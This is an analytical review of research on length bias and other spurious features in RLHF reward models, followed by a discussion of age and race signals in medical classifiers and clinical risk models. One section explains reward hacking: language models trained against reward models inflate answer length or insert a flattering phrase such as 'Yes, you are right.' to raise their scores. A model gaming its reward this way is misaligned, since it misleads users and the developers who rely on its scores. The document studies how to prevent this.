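In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) aim for length to make no difference to the score when correctness is the same. They do not require scores to be unrelated to length overall. They tested this on grade-school math questions, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. For each question they collected an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a wordy version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that meets the target should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or wordy.

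None of the five reward models they tested did. An older one, based on the DeBERTa language model, favored wordy answers. Several newer ones sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias. They also cite Bu and colleagues, who had earlier observed that length corrections often overcorrect.

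A developer can easily overcorrect by making the score uncorrelated with length. Let Q be the quality of an answer and L its length, both with variance 1, and suppose their correlation is 0.3 because better answers tend to cover more. The score Q + vL has a covariance of 0.3 + v with length, so it is uncorrelated with length only when v = −0.3, which penalizes the longer of two equally good answers. Erasing every linear trace of the tube caused the same problem in the chest-tube example, where it reversed the tube's effect. Balancing the training data can also overcorrect, as it did in the 200 invented reviews.

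Some published corrections for reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) do aim at zero correlation between score and length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then penalizes the reward model for any correlation between its scores and that prediction. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a penalty based on the invariance theory of Veitch and colleagues. The first pushes the scores toward the same distribution at every length across all answers, and the second does this separately among preferred and rejected answers, which comes closer to holding quality fixed.

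Fein and colleagues instead average the reward model's representations of wordy correct answers, do the same for concise correct answers, and use the difference between the two averages as the direction for length. They then project that direction out of every representation, as null-space projection does, with a setting α for how much of it to remove. Because both sets answer the same questions correctly, the direction should contain little information about quality. A smaller α would remove only part of the direction, but for length they used α = 1, which removes all of it. This closed the gaps between concise and wordy answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones.

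Fein and colleagues want expressions of doubt to keep some effect on the score. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. All five models preferred wrong answers without the hedge, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained it. After they removed the direction for hedging, each model preferred the direct answer on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged one where it had not. Removing the direction eliminated a general penalty for hedging and left an effect that depended on the rest of the answer.

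### Varying the strength of the correction

Wang, Zhao and colleagues gave their penalty an adjustable weight, which they set between 0.1 and 100 in their tests on length. They sorted answers into 10, 20 or 30 groups by length and penalized differences between the groups' scores. They then generated 50 answers per prompt and ranked them with each reward model. Shorter answers ranked higher as the penalty grew stronger. Changing the weight therefore changes how much length affects the ranking, but this test does not show which weight identifies the best answers.

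In another experiment, closer to that question, they altered three sets of reviews so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food or music. They then used rewards from each reward model to train Llama-3 8B to classify the reviews. The table gives accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, followed by the size of the remaining bias (0 means none), both averaged over three concepts.

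| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Penalty across all answers | Penalty within preferred and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants (Yelp) | 70.1 / 13.9 | 97.7 / 3.8 | 98.6 / 0.6 |
| Films (IMDB) | 73.9 / 18.2 | 88.0 / 11.7 | 57.6 / 6.2 |
| Shoes (Amazon) | 67.0 / 9.9 | 65.3 / 2.3 | 82.4 / 1.8 |

On film reviews, the classifier with an intermediate bias was the most accurate, as an advocate of partial control would expect, but on the other two datasets the least biased classifier was. The film result is also hard to trust. A two-label classifier that gets only 57.6% of reviews right has probably failed in training, since much smaller models have exceeded 90%. Losing one clue about music or acting can't explain so large a drop.

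Zhao and colleagues divide their test pairs by whether the better answer is the longer one. It is longer in 58% of pairs, which form the majority group. A model that used only length would get all of these right and all the others wrong. Their correction lowered accuracy on the majority, raised it on the minority and slightly lowered it overall. They do not count the overall drop as a loss of skill, because some of the original model's accuracy came from the shortcut. Measured accuracy also depends on the labels. If raters reward padding, a reward model that correctly ignores it will rank some pairs differently from the raters, and those pairs will be counted as errors.

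### Results on pairs with matched and mismatched style

The RM-Bench benchmark avoids some of this difficulty because its labels record which answer is correct or appropriate, not which one a rater liked. It has a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting for each answer. In Easy pairs the better answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal pairs the styles match, and in Hard pairs the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The gap between a reward model's accuracy on Easy and Hard pairs is a rough measure of how much the model relies on style.

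Wang, Donoway and Murfet used the benchmark to correct a reward model and to test it. They started from Google's language model Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 training pairs. For each pair, they estimated how giving it more weight would change the errors on Easy, Normal and Hard. They then chose weights that should raise the Easy error and lower the Hard error, and retrained. Where a weight was negative, they swapped the pair's preferred and rejected answers.

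They tried several targets and a simple alternative that set the weights from the difference in length alone. The table orders the results by the Easy–Hard gap. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark. Each row averages five runs except the last, which is a single run.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Mean of the three | Easy minus Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 45.2 | 77.4 |
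| Separate targets for each subject | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 29.4 | 73.1 |
| Milder general target | 80.8 | 69.8 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 29.3 | 77.2 |
| Stronger general target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 17.0 | 76.0 |
| Length-only weights | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 61.7 | −25.7 | 64.6 |

The mean is highest when the reward model keeps about two thirds of its original gap, but the improvement is small, so this is at most weak support for partial control. The milder target gained 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.5. The separate targets gained 1.7 but lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2. No version ended near a gap of zero, so the table does not include complete removal.

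The length-only version went far past zero. Its formula, for pairs within one standard deviation of the average length difference, was roughly

weight = 0.97 − 2.47z

where z is how far the preferred answer's length advantage exceeds the average, in standard deviations. The weight turns negative at z = 0.39. At z = 1 it is −1.5, so the pair counts one and a half times as evidence for the answer that people rejected. These weights teach a preference for short answers, and the single run scored 9.4 points lower on RewardBench 2 than ordinary training in the same experiment. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did not tune the strength and say that a different one might work better. The result is a warning about crude corrections, and says little about what a precise removal of length would cost.

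Length can also be a valid sign of the right answer. RM-Bench includes questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response is a helpful answer, and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually short. With the stronger general target, accuracy on the Easy version of these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of this loss to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. The method had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and reversed 27% of them. When the researchers set all of these pairs' weights back to 1, accuracy on the harmless questions recovered to 83.0%, and the overall gain on Hard pairs did not shrink. Most of the damage therefore came from suppressing examples that taught the model not to refuse. A more precise correction could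 avoid it, because a reward model can tell a refusal from a helpful answer without relying on length.

Better training data can reduce the conflict between Easy and Hard. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, and one with 8 billion parameters reached 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. Khani and Liang saw a similar pattern as they added labeled examples. However, three of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested come from the Skywork series, so a high score on RM-Bench does not guarantee that length has no effect when correctness is held fixed.

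### Choosing among solutions to math problems

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *CoLD* that such models gave a step a higher score after another language model made it wordier without changing its meaning. The simplest remedy subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each token. CoLD adds a second network that estimates the part of the score due to wordy style, and trains it together with the reward model.

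In their tests, a language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose the one whose lowest step score was highest. The table shows the percentage of chosen solutions that were correct, with their average length in parentheses.

| Solutions written by | Test | No correction | Plain length penalty | CoLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | MATH500 | 44.8 (556) | 44.8 (495) | 49.2 (313) |
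| Llama-3-70B | GSM-Plus | 71.0 (325) | 71.5 (300) | 73.8 (203) |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MATH500 | 37.0 (555) | 37.6 (449) | 37.2 (376) |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | GSM-Plus | 59.5 (336) | 59.1 (314) | 61.4 (239) |
| MuggleMath-13B | MATH500 | 30.4 (411) | 30.0 (376) | 31.4 (309) |
| MuggleMath-13B | GSM-Plus | 59.1 (288) | 59.3 (281) | 60.3 (243) |

The plain penalty lowered accuracy in two of the six comparisons, by 0.4 points each time, which amounts to two problems on the 500-problem MATH500. These results are too weak to show that a plain penalty harms correctness, but they show that it helps very little. CoLD chose much shorter solutions than the uncorrected model, and more of them were correct in all six comparisons. The larger correction worked better for this task, although CoLD's extra training may account for some of the gain.

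The shape of the length effect may explain why a fixed penalty per token works poorly. Zhao and colleagues found that the reward rose steeply with length among short answers, then flattened, and sometimes fell slightly for very long ones. If the bonus for length grows to 1 point at 100 words and stays there, a penalty of 0.4 points per 100 words leaves a 100-word answer with a bonus of 0.6 and a 400-word answer with −0.6. The reward model gave both lengths the same bonus, but the penalty puts the longer answer 1.2 points behind. Halving the penalty would halve this new error but leave more of the original bias in favor of 100-word answers over 20-word ones.

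### Training on pairs that are equally good

A developer can also teach a model that a feature should not matter by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious feature. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study this for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The language model's own probabilities then supply the scores. If m is the difference between the scores of two tied answers, and each is equally likely to count as the winner, the average training error is

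½ log(1 + exp(−m)) + ½ log(1 + exp(m))

The loss on a tie is smallest when the model gives both answers the same score, so training on ties pushes the feature's effect toward zero. A few ties reduce the effect, and many nearly remove it. The push grows with the difference between the two scores, so a tie whose answers already score equally doesn't change the model. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties with the largest score differences.

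In a simulation, accuracy on data where the spurious features carried no information was 71.0% without ties. It rose to 77.1% with 100 random ties, 80.2% with 100 selected ties and 81.1% with all 500. Accuracy on data with the original link fell from 86.0% to 84.2%. Llama-3.2-1B was also trained on two artificial tasks. In one, it chose between hotels whose descriptions included irrelevant details such as the building's age. In the other, it had to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and the safe answers usually contained more of a certain emoji.

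| Task | Original link: no ties | Original link: all ties | No link: no ties | No link: all ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 86.0 | 84.2 | 71.0 | 81.1 |
| Hotels | 97.8 | 97.9 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| Emojis | 96.1 | 92.6 | 71.1 | 84.0 |

For emojis, the ties lose 3.5 points while the link lasts and gain 12.9 points if it disappears. If the link disappears in a share q of the cases the model meets in use and stays the same in the rest, ties are worthwhile when q is above 3.5/(3.5 + 12.9), or 21%. In the simulation, the threshold is 15%. For hotels, the ties lose nothing, because the model could learn the choice from price, distance and stars.

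All these features are irrelevant by construction, so the right target for their effect is zero. None of the tests involved length. It is much harder to make pairs of equally good answers that differ in length, because cutting an answer in half usually changes how good it is, while adding or removing an emoji does not.

Higher accuracy does not necessarily mean less reliance on a feature. When Moya and colleagues added the ties to a hotel model they had already trained, instead of training a new one, its accuracy without the link rose to 86.9%, but the average squared score difference between tied answers also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8.

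### Answers written to score well

In all these accuracy tests, the reward model judged answers that had not been adapted to it. During training, however, a language model learns to produce more of whatever scores well, which can raise the score without improving the answers. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it is the best argument for removing the effect of length completely.

The usual training objective is the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. The model that maximizes it multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a phrase adds v to the score and has no relation to the rest of the answer, training multiplies the odds that an answer contains it by

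exp(v/β)

Suppose 10% of answers contain the phrase at the start. The second column below shows the phrase's effect on a fixed comparison between two otherwise equal answers.

| Score added by the phrase | Chance of winning | Answers with the phrase after training, β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 11% | 23% |
| 0.025 | 50.6% | 12% | 58% |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 15% | 94% |
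| 0.10 | 52.5% | 23% | more than 99.9% |

A bonus of 0.05 would barely affect accuracy on fixed pairs, but with β = 0.01 it puts the phrase in nearly every answer. Halving the bonus still leaves the phrase in most of them. To keep the phrase's odds from more than roughly tripling, the developer has to reduce the effect to about β or less, which at β = 0.01 is hardly different from removing it. A larger β keeps the language model closer to its starting point and makes a small remaining effect tolerable, just as a limit on the size of a shift favored an intermediate coefficient in anchor regression.

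Training a language model against the reward model also removes the reason for keeping the feature's effect. An answer's length, or a phrase in it, can be evidence of quality when writers aren't trying to raise the score. Once the language model makes good and bad answers alike longer, or adds the phrase to both, the feature no longer helps distinguish them.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with β starting at 0.01. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer in 80% of their training pairs and to the start of the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained Llama-3 8B against each reward model and generated 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the penalty applied across all answers, and 19.78% with the penalty applied separately to preferred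 and rejected answers.

This is direct evidence that the reward model's treatment of a phrase carries over to the language model, but the measure exaggerates the differences. If every answer independently had the same chance of containing the phrase, a 96.8% chance would produce the 19.78% figure, since 0.968 to the power of 50 is about 0.20. The corresponding chance for the ordinary reward model is 99.8%. Prompts surely differ, so the true share of answers with the phrase may be much lower than 96.8%, but it cannot be calculated from the published figures. The language model already tended to use the phrase before this training, because its earlier training had included the preferred answers. The user's suggested answer was also always correct in these prompts, so the phrase was true.

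Choosing the best of a few answers exploits a reward model's errors less than training does, because it can only pick from answers already generated. Suppose quality and length are unrelated, each with variance 1, and the score is quality plus 0.2 times length. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has an average quality of 1.73, compared with 1.77 if length had no effect on the score, and its length is on average 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who only selects among a few answers can therefore accept a leftover length effect that could do real damage in training.

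People can also adapt to a classifier. A writer who knows that a high score makes a review look positive can add one to any review, and someone who wants a harmful text to pass a filter can add words that the filter treats as harmless. Khani and Liang's robust error covers the extreme case, in which every text contains the most damaging value of the feature. If the learned effect is 0.10, a writer can change the decision only for texts within 0.10 of the threshold, so partial control limits the damage, but those are also the texts for which keeping the effect was useful.

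A small amount of manipulation can cancel the benefit of using the token on ambiguous film reviews. With the chances from the earlier example, 0.55 with the token and 0.45 without it, a classifier that uses the token is right on 55% of honest ambiguous reviews, compared with 50% for one that guesses. If a share q of the ambiguous reviews come from writers who add the token to a negative review, the classifier that uses the token gets all of these wrong, while guessing still gets half of them right. Using the token is therefore worse than guessing when 0.55(1 − q) is below 0.50, which happens when q exceeds about 9%.

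## Medical classifiers and demographic signals

Researchers disagree about whether a patient's age, sex or race is a spurious feature in a given medical model. Glaucoma becomes much more common with age, so signs of an old retina are some evidence of glaucoma. But if the healthy people in the training data are unusually young, age will look more informative than it is. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, treat the effect of a demographic signal as the sum of a biological part, which may improve predictions, and a shortcut, which may do harm. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, regard demographic features as potential shortcuts that a model should not use. But they add that if a feature directly causes a disease, developers should match the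 model's reliance on it to its true causal effect rather than remove that reliance entirely. Race is more contentious than age because it is a social category that often stands in for income, living conditions and access to care.

### Turning the age signal up and down

Brown and colleagues trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. In *shortcut testing*, each network also predicts the patient's age, using the same internal representation for both tasks. During training, the errors on age produce a gradient, which is a correction to the shared part of the network. Multiplying this gradient by a positive number makes the representation encode age more strongly, and a negative number makes it encode age less. The researchers trained 125 models, five for each of 25 multipliers.

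A linear probe trained to predict age from each model's final representation measured how much age information the model contained. A network trained only to predict age was off by 6.4 years on average, and guessing the mean age for everyone was off by 13.6. Models trained with different multipliers had probe errors spanning this range. Models trained without the age task were off by 11.9 years, so ordinary training had already produced an intermediate level of age information.

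Their fairness measure, *separation*, describes how error rates change with age. They fitted one curve to the chance of detecting effusion in patients who had it and another to the chance of a false alarm in those who did not. Separation is the average steepness of the two curves. A value of 0.01 means the odds change by about 10.5% per decade of age, and 0.02 means about 22%.

The researchers repeated the test after dropping some images to strengthen or remove the link between age and effusion. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A negative correlation in the last column means models that encoded less information about age tended to be fairer.

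| Data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Average AUC | Correlation of age error with separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | about 0 | 0.883 | 0.116 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 |

On the original data, the diagnosis did not noticeably improve when models encoded more age information than they do under ordinary training. Encoding less made them slightly fairer but less accurate. On the biased data, the models with the least age information had about half the separation of the others and were only slightly less accurate. No level of age encoding was best for both accuracy and fairness. Brown and colleagues plotted all 125 models but did not look for an optimal level, because their aim was to detect shortcuts.

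The high AUC on the biased data is also a poor guide to accuracy in a clinic. The number of test images fell from 17,723 to 15,148, which suggests that Brown and colleagues changed the test data in the same way as the training data. If so, the models gained accuracy from an exaggerated link that few clinics would see in their own data.

As with adjustable erasure, the multiplier controls how much the representation reveals about age, not the learned effect of age on the diagnosis. Among models with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, separation averaged 0.0016 with balanced data and 0.0384 with biased data. Shortcut testing therefore provides only indirect evidence about partial control.

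In a test on enlarged hearts, models that encoded less about race were fairer and just as accurate, so there was no reason to keep the signal. In a test on acne, patients with the condition were 18.6 years younger on average than those with other skin conditions, and the models missed acne more often in older people. Changing how much the models encoded about age had no clear effect on this difference in missed cases, so the cause was probably something else, such as a shortage of older patients with acne in the training data.

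### Moving models to other hospitals

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On the Boston data, models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups in missed diagnoses. Several training methods closed these gaps with little loss of AUC. However, in models that detect whether an X-ray is normal, fairer error rates came with larger differences between groups in calibration.

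A model's fairness on the Boston data did not reliably predict its fairness on the other data. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, models that were fairer on the Boston data tended to be less fair on the other data. Choosing the model whose representation contained the least information about the attribute led to smaller fairness gaps on the other data than choosing the model that was fairest on the Boston data.

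This agrees with the two-feature model, but Yang and colleagues compared fairness and considered only models whose AUC was within 5% of the best ordinary model's. Their result supports choosing the accurate model that encodes the least demographic information, and that model may still encode some.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, found that standard methods rarely come close to removing all demographic information. On chest X-rays, even after the strongest removal they report, a classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the representation with an AUC of about 0.6, down from 0.98. They suspect that earlier studies found benefits from removal because the methods had left some of the information in place.

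They also show why complete removal can do harm. If a representation has the same distribution in two groups, the model must flag the same share of patients, q, in both. When a share π of a group has the disease, its error rate is at least the difference between q and π. The two groups' error rates therefore satisfy

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease, and the distributions must match across the groups, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. Requiring the distributions to match only among patients with the same diagnosis avoids this problem, as it did for the chest-tube classifier.

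On Dutch census data, matching the groups as a whole reduced AUC from 0.90 to 0.71 and raised the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. Matching within each outcome gave an AUC of 0.89 and a gap of 0.03. For detecting fluid in the lungs on X-rays, both approaches lowered AUC only from 0.84 to 0.83 and reduced the gap in error rates. But both made calibration less equal between men and women. The difference in how far the average prediction missed the actual rate grew from 1 point to 10 with overall matching and to 7 with matching within each diagnosis.

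Parikh and colleagues recommend keeping only the demographic information needed for accurate, robust and fair predictions. In their experiments, weaker settings balanced accuracy and equal treatment of the groups better than the strongest setting did.

Removing age from a classifier can reduce its accuracy for two reasons. The model may have used age to guess the diagnosis, or the signs of disease may resemble the signs of aging, so that erasing age also erases some signs of disease. To distinguish these causes, Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, erased age and sex from the representations of six pretrained image models. AUC fell in all 12 tests, by as much as 0.09 on a glaucoma dataset whose healthy people were younger than its patients. Sharma then paired each patient with a healthy person of similar age, and in the larger datasets also of the same sex, so that the matched traits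 no longer predicted the diagnosis. After matching, erasure lowered AUC by no more than 0.005, the smallest loss the test could reliably detect.

The models had therefore used age and sex to predict the diagnosis, which is not always a mistake. The glaucoma dataset probably exaggerates a real link between glaucoma and age, so it may be worth keeping some of the age effect, but less than appears in the training data.

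### Risk models with and without race

A clinical risk model uses a patient's records to estimate the chance of an event such as cancer. Developers can fit the same model with and without race as an input and compare the results.

Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer*, using a model that selects current and former smokers for screening. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* reports a similar comparison. The table shows the number of events each model predicted divided by the number that occurred, so 1 is ideal.

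| Event and group | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer death, African American | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| Lung cancer death, Hispanic American | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Lung cancer death, White | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Advanced breast cancer, Black | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Advanced breast cancer, Asian | 1.00 | 1.28 |

Without race, both models underestimated the risk for Black patients. Landy and colleagues calculated that removing race would reduce the number of African Americans eligible for lung screening by 39% and increase the numbers of eligible Hispanic and Asian Americans by 108% and 73%. By the estimates of the original model, which includes race, the African Americans who lost eligibility would have gained 18.5 days of life from screening, compared with about 14 days for the newly eligible people in the other two groups. This comparison assumes that the original model is correct.

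The results for colorectal cancer were mixed. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients after surgery. The models with and without race both had an overall AUC of 0.75. Without race, the model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. Including race mostly corrected this. The next table shows what happened when a predicted risk of 5% or more led to closer monitoring. Each cell gives the percentage without race, then with race.

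| Group | Recurrences missed | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1 / 7.9 | 69.1 / 64.1 | 62.7 / 60.4 |
| Black | 8.3 / 7.0 | 65.0 / 74.9 | 72.5 / 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 12.0 / 9.2 | 70.0 / 75.7 | 65.2 / 66.2 |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0 / 1.6 | 64.4 / 81.9 | 65.7 / 67.5 |

With race included, the model missed fewer recurrences in the three minority groups but gave more false alarms. Net benefit combines the two, and a 5% threshold implies that finding one recurrence is worth 19 false alarms. For Black patients, net benefit was slightly higher without race in the model, even though the predictions were less well calibrated. The groups are small, and many of these differences are within the margin of error.

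A study of hospital admissions found the opposite result for missed cases. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained networks on emergency visits to a Boston hospital. Overall accuracy was 0.7675 with or without race. But including race lowered the share of Black patients' actual admissions that the model predicted (its sensitivity) from 0.535 to 0.432.

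### Why including race can help or harm

Including race moves a group's predictions toward the rate in that group's records. Suppose that patients in two racial groups have identical clinical records, but the recorded risk is 4% in the group that makes up 80% of patients and 6% in the other. A model without race predicts a risk of 4.4% for everyone. If doctors order a test when the predicted risk is at least 5%, nobody gets one. A model with race predicts 6% for the smaller group, so all of its members get the test.

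If the recorded rates are instead 6% in the larger group and 3% in the smaller one, the model without group membership estimates 5.4% for everyone, so everyone gets the test. Adding group membership lowers the smaller group's estimate to 3%, so its members no longer get the test. The lung cancer data resemble the first case, because African Americans had a higher risk of death than White people with similar records. The admission data resemble the second, because the hospital admitted 29% of Black patients and 43% of White patients.

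Accuracy can hide such changes. The test data for hospital admission included 7,113 Black patients who were admitted and 17,960 who were not. The model with race missed about 735 more admissions than the model without it, but made about 774 fewer false predictions of admission. These changes almost cancel out, so accuracy for Black patients rose by only 0.16 percentage points. With either model, a lower threshold would catch more admissions but also produce more false predictions of admission.

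The records may also be biased, as in the toxicity data. An admission reflects a decision by doctors and patients, which may differ from what the patient needed. If doctors sent home Black patients who should have stayed, those discharges appear in the data as correct, and a well-calibrated model will repeat the mistake. Deaths from lung cancer are less prone to this bias. Khor and colleagues inferred recurrences partly from patients' use of health care, so their labels may contain errors too.

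More accurate predictions may not benefit patients much. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, found that including race made risk estimates considerably more accurate but brought only modest clinical gains, because most people received the same recommendation with or without it, and those whose recommendation changed had little to gain or lose. In the first example above, the net gain from testing a person with a 6% risk is 0.06 − 0.94/19, or about 0.01 of the value of finding one case, compared with 0.26 for a person with a 30% risk.

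These studies compare models that use race fully with models that omit it, so they measure how much removing race helps or harms but do not test reducing its effect. In the first example, an estimate halfway between the two models would be 5.2% for the smaller group, which is still high enough to qualify for a test but would not be if the threshold were 5.5%.

Landy and colleagues tested removing race from only one part of their lung cancer screening model. The first part estimates the risk of lung cancer death, and the second estimates life expectancy. Being African American raises the estimated benefit of screening through the first part and lowers it through the second. Removing race only from the second part made 13% more African Americans eligible, but 26% fewer Asian Americans and 14% fewer Hispanic Americans. They therefore also calculated each person's life expectancy as if the person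 were White and used whichever result gave the larger benefit. This again made about 13% more African Americans eligible, and nobody lost eligibility. The online version of the model now uses this method, so race still affects the estimated cancer risk, but a lower life expectancy linked to race does not reduce a patient's estimated benefit.

### Replacing race with more direct measures

If race predicts an outcome because it is linked to something else, a developer can try to measure that other factor instead. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 48,170 Americans in which premature mortality was 60% higher among Black participants than among White ones. The difference disappeared after adjusting for income, education, food security and other social conditions. If a model included those measures, race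 would not improve its predictions, so the accurate target for race's effect would be zero.

Several replacements have worked well by some measures:

- **Birth after a cesarean.** An older calculator gave Black and Hispanic women a 15–18% lower chance of a successful vaginal birth. The 2021 version replaced race with clinical factors such as chronic high blood pressure and performed equally well.
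- **Kidney function.** An older formula raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, which delayed diagnosis and access to transplants. A formula without race that uses two substances in the blood, creatinine and cystatin C, is more accurate than race-free formulas that use only one.
- **Heart disease.** The PREVENT model replaced race with biomarkers, medication history and a measure of social deprivation and predicted about as well as the older model. But the share of Black adults it rated as high risk fell from 10.9% to 5.1%, and some cardiologists worry that fewer will receive preventive treatment.

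Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, examined a calculator for urinary infections in young children. Its developers had replaced race with fever duration and history of infection. Overall sensitivity stayed at about 95%, and the gap between Black and other children narrowed. The recommendation on whether to collect urine by catheter changed for 34 of 112 Black children, from no to yes in 27 cases. Anderson and colleagues assigned values to the possible outcomes and found no significant change in expected benefit, overall or between groups.

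The evidence for neighborhood data is less clear. In *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study*, models that used race, neighborhood measures or both had broadly similar calibration, although the model with both did best in most comparisons. Good measures are also hard to get. Horsfall and colleagues cite a study in which stable housing was a strong predictor of hospitalization but was missing from the records of 58% of patients.

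Removing a feature sometimes doesn't reduce a classifier's performance, even when nothing replaces it. *External validation of the international IgA nephropathy prediction tool* reports that the tool ranked kidney patients almost equally well with race (0.753) and without it (0.754). However, the patients were all from a Thai cohort, so race probably varied too little among them to help with ranking.

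### The case for zero effect whatever the accuracy

One argument for removing race is that patients with similar clinical characteristics should receive the same care regardless of race. Khor and colleagues call this principle fairness in treatment, and it does not depend on accuracy. A racial category is also a crude description of a person's ancestry or circumstances, and using it in medicine can encourage the belief that health inequalities are biological. Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be better suited to checking a model for unfairness than to making its predictions.

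Manski (2021) replies in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* that the purpose of a risk assessment is to help the patient by predicting as well as possible. On this view, race is a predictor like any other, and nobody needs to show that it causes the disease. Some patients may find its use offensive but still accept it if the health benefit is large enough. The lung screening results support this reply, because ignoring race would deny screening to many African Americans who could benefit from it. Coots and colleagues' results weaken it, because the benefit can be small enough for a patient or a health system to forgo on principle.

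Reducing the effect of race does not settle this dispute, because two patients who differ only in race would still receive different estimates, which violates fairness in treatment. Khor and colleagues contrast this principle with fairness in outcome, which would give a disadvantaged group more resources so that it can reach similar health. They point out that researchers have sometimes satisfied both principles by replacing race with other clinical measures, without losing accuracy for any group.
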